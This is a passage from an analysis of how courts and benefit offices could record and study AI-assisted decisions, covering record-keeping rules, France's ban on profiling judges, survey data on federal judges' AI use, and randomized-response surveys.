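| Field | EU AI Act, once it applies | US federal AI and records rules | Published immigration court data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment rule and pool | Not required | Not required | Absent, though court and dates help |
| Decision-maker | Only for remote biometric identification | Not required by the AI rules | Yes |
| Whether staff used the tool in this case | Partly, if the log can be matched to the case | Not required | Absent |
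| Model version | Not listed | Software only if the agency built or significantly modified it | Absent |
| Prompt and output | Not listed | If saved in an agency system and used officially | Absent |
| Provisional judgment | Not required | Not required | Absent |
| Final decision | Not required | Under ordinary records law | Yes |
| Reason for override | Not required | Not required | Absent |
| Appeal | Not required | Agencies must offer review, but need not link it to the tool's output | Yes |
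| Second decision | Not required | Not required | Absent |

A study of consistency has to link records of the tool, which European law will focus on, with records of the judge, which American court data focus on. Tool logs also omit cases in which nobody opened the tool, so an office that kept only those logs would have no comparison group.

Immigration courts could close part of the gap by publishing the dates on which each judge gained access to AI tools. Researchers could then check whether the spread of grant rates changed more among judges who gained a tool than among those who did not yet have one. This would still measure only level noise, and how well it did so would depend on the order in which judges received the tools.

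### Profiling judges and measuring staff

Some legislators consider part of this record-keeping dangerous. France's justice reform law of March 2019 forbids anyone to reuse the identities of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices, with a penalty of up to five years in prison. The Constitutional Council upheld the ban because profiling might expose judges to pressure or encourage litigants to shop for a favourable court. A French researcher who published judge-by-judge figures like those TRAC publishes on American asylum judges could face prosecution.

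A researcher can measure the rate of disagreement from pairs of decisions on the same case without knowing who made them. To separate level noise from pattern noise, the researcher has to know which decisions came from the same person, but a code for each person is enough. Codes offer little protection in a court with three judges, where anyone can match them to published rulings. The ban appears in the provisions on publishing court decisions, so it may not stop a court from studying itself, although a cautious court would want the legislature to confirm this.

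When judges are assigned at random, litigants who know which judges are lenient can't use that knowledge to pick one. The knowledge can still influence what happens afterwards, since the asylum seekers in Fischman's data were more likely to give up when they drew a strict judge.

The risk of pressure on judges is harder to dismiss. A court president could use leniency figures to decide promotions, and judges might then adjust their rulings to stay near the average. Approval rates also vary by chance, so some judges would be penalized for bad luck. Under the safest arrangement, an outside body would hold the key to the codes, each judge would see only their own figure, and the figures could not be used in appraisals. A government intent on pressuring judges could still break those rules, which in some countries may be a good reason to collect only unlinked pairs of decisions.

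Keeping prompts also affects claimants' privacy, because prompts may contain medical histories and family disputes. A separate archive would be another place they could leak from. An office can store each prompt in the case file, under the access rules that already apply there, and give researchers only the coded fields. Data protection law may shorten how long the office can keep the prompts, and the AI Act's six-month minimum has an explicit exception for such law.

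The measurements can also change the behaviour they record. If managers count overrides, staff who want to avoid scrutiny will override less. Caseworkers can easily fake a provisional judgment by reading the tool's advice on a phone first and entering a figure close to it. Recording a figure first may also make people more attached to it, so that they rely less on the advice. An office can check for this by asking for provisional judgments in a random part of its cases and comparing the final decisions with those in the rest. Blind second decisions are harder to manipulate, since nobody knows which claims a colleague will also decide.

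### Written reasons for rejecting advice

In 2022 the South China Morning Post reported that judges in China must consult an AI system in every case and explain in writing if they reject its recommendation. That explanation is one of the fields the other systems leave out. Practice may be looser. The Supreme People's Court issued guidance in December 2022 that lets users decide whether to accept AI assistance, and the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice describes a sentencing tool that judges are free to ignore.

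If courts enforce a rule that judges must explain each departure from the tool's advice, they get a record of the reasons, but they also make disagreeing more work than agreeing. Suppose a judge would reject the advice in 30 of 100 cases and each explanation takes 20 minutes. Rejecting it in all 30 would take ten hours of explanation and accepting it would take none, so the judge will accept the advice in some of those cases. The remaining explanations would come mainly from the cases in which the judge felt most strongly, and the court would wrongly conclude that judges rarely disagree with the tool. The brief reasons that Kentucky judges gave for their overrides took little time to write but also reveal little.

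A court can ask judges for their reasons in a random tenth of cases, whether or not they follow the AI's advice, so that agreeing saves them no time. The court would also learn whether judges who accept the advice had a reason of their own or simply adopted it.

### AI use that no log captures

An institution can log only the tools it provides. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 US federal judges in December 2025, and 112 replied. Just over 60 per cent of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, and 22.4 per cent did so weekly or daily. The most common tools were Westlaw's AI research tools (38.4 per cent) and ChatGPT (28.6 per cent). Only 4.5 per cent used AI to inform decisions and 1.8 per cent to make them, while 30 per cent used it for legal research. Research can still affect the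 outcome, since a model's answers in Yao and colleagues' refund experiments depended heavily on which past cases it was given.

The headline figure describes the 112 judges who answered. Sampling error gives it a margin of about 9 points either way, but non-response adds much more uncertainty. The rate in the whole sample would be 14 per cent if none of the judges who did not reply had used AI, and 91 per cent if all of them had. Jaitley and colleagues acknowledge that judges with a strong interest in AI, or some discomfort about revealing their use, may have been more or less likely to respond.

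Even judges who are willing to answer a survey do not report their own AI use reliably. When a later question asked what they used AI for, 51 per cent chose "I don't use AI in my work", but fifteen of those judges had already reported using a listed tool, three of them weekly. One other judge was not certain whether staff used any type of AI, and another did not know. A third does not use AI but hears research findings from a spouse who does, which a court system would not log.

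Bans do not solve the problem. About a fifth of the judges formally prohibit their staff from using AI, but many of ICML's reviewers broke a similar ban. An approved tool that is as good as the public ones and keeps its own log probably does more than a ban to reveal AI use. Pakistan's trial suggests that providing a tool may not be enough, because many judges who had taken only the general course seldom used the court's tool.

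A court that wants an honest estimate can ask in a way that protects each respondent. Each judge privately tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads and answers truthfully if it lands tails. A "yes" then incriminates nobody, but half of the answers are truthful, so

share answering yes = 0.5 + 0.5 × true rate of use

If 65 per cent answer yes, the true rate is about 30 per cent. The protection makes the estimate less precise. With 112 answers, the margin of error would be about 18 points, twice that of a direct question. The method also gives a rate only for the whole court, so it cannot fill in the record of any single case.

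A random trial is still useful when some AI use goes unrecorded, because it compares the official tool with whatever staff do without it, and that is the choice the office faces.

Jaitley and colleagues found that a third of the judges permit their staff to use AI, 17.6 per cent discourage it without a formal ban, and 24.1 per cent have no official policy. Courts that assign cases randomly therefore send litigants to chambers with different AI rules by chance. Judges who permit AI may differ from the others in many ways, so simply comparing them would mislead. But if courts recorded each chambers' policy and the date of every change, researchers could compare a judge's decisions before and after a change with those of colleagues in the same court whose policy stayed the same.
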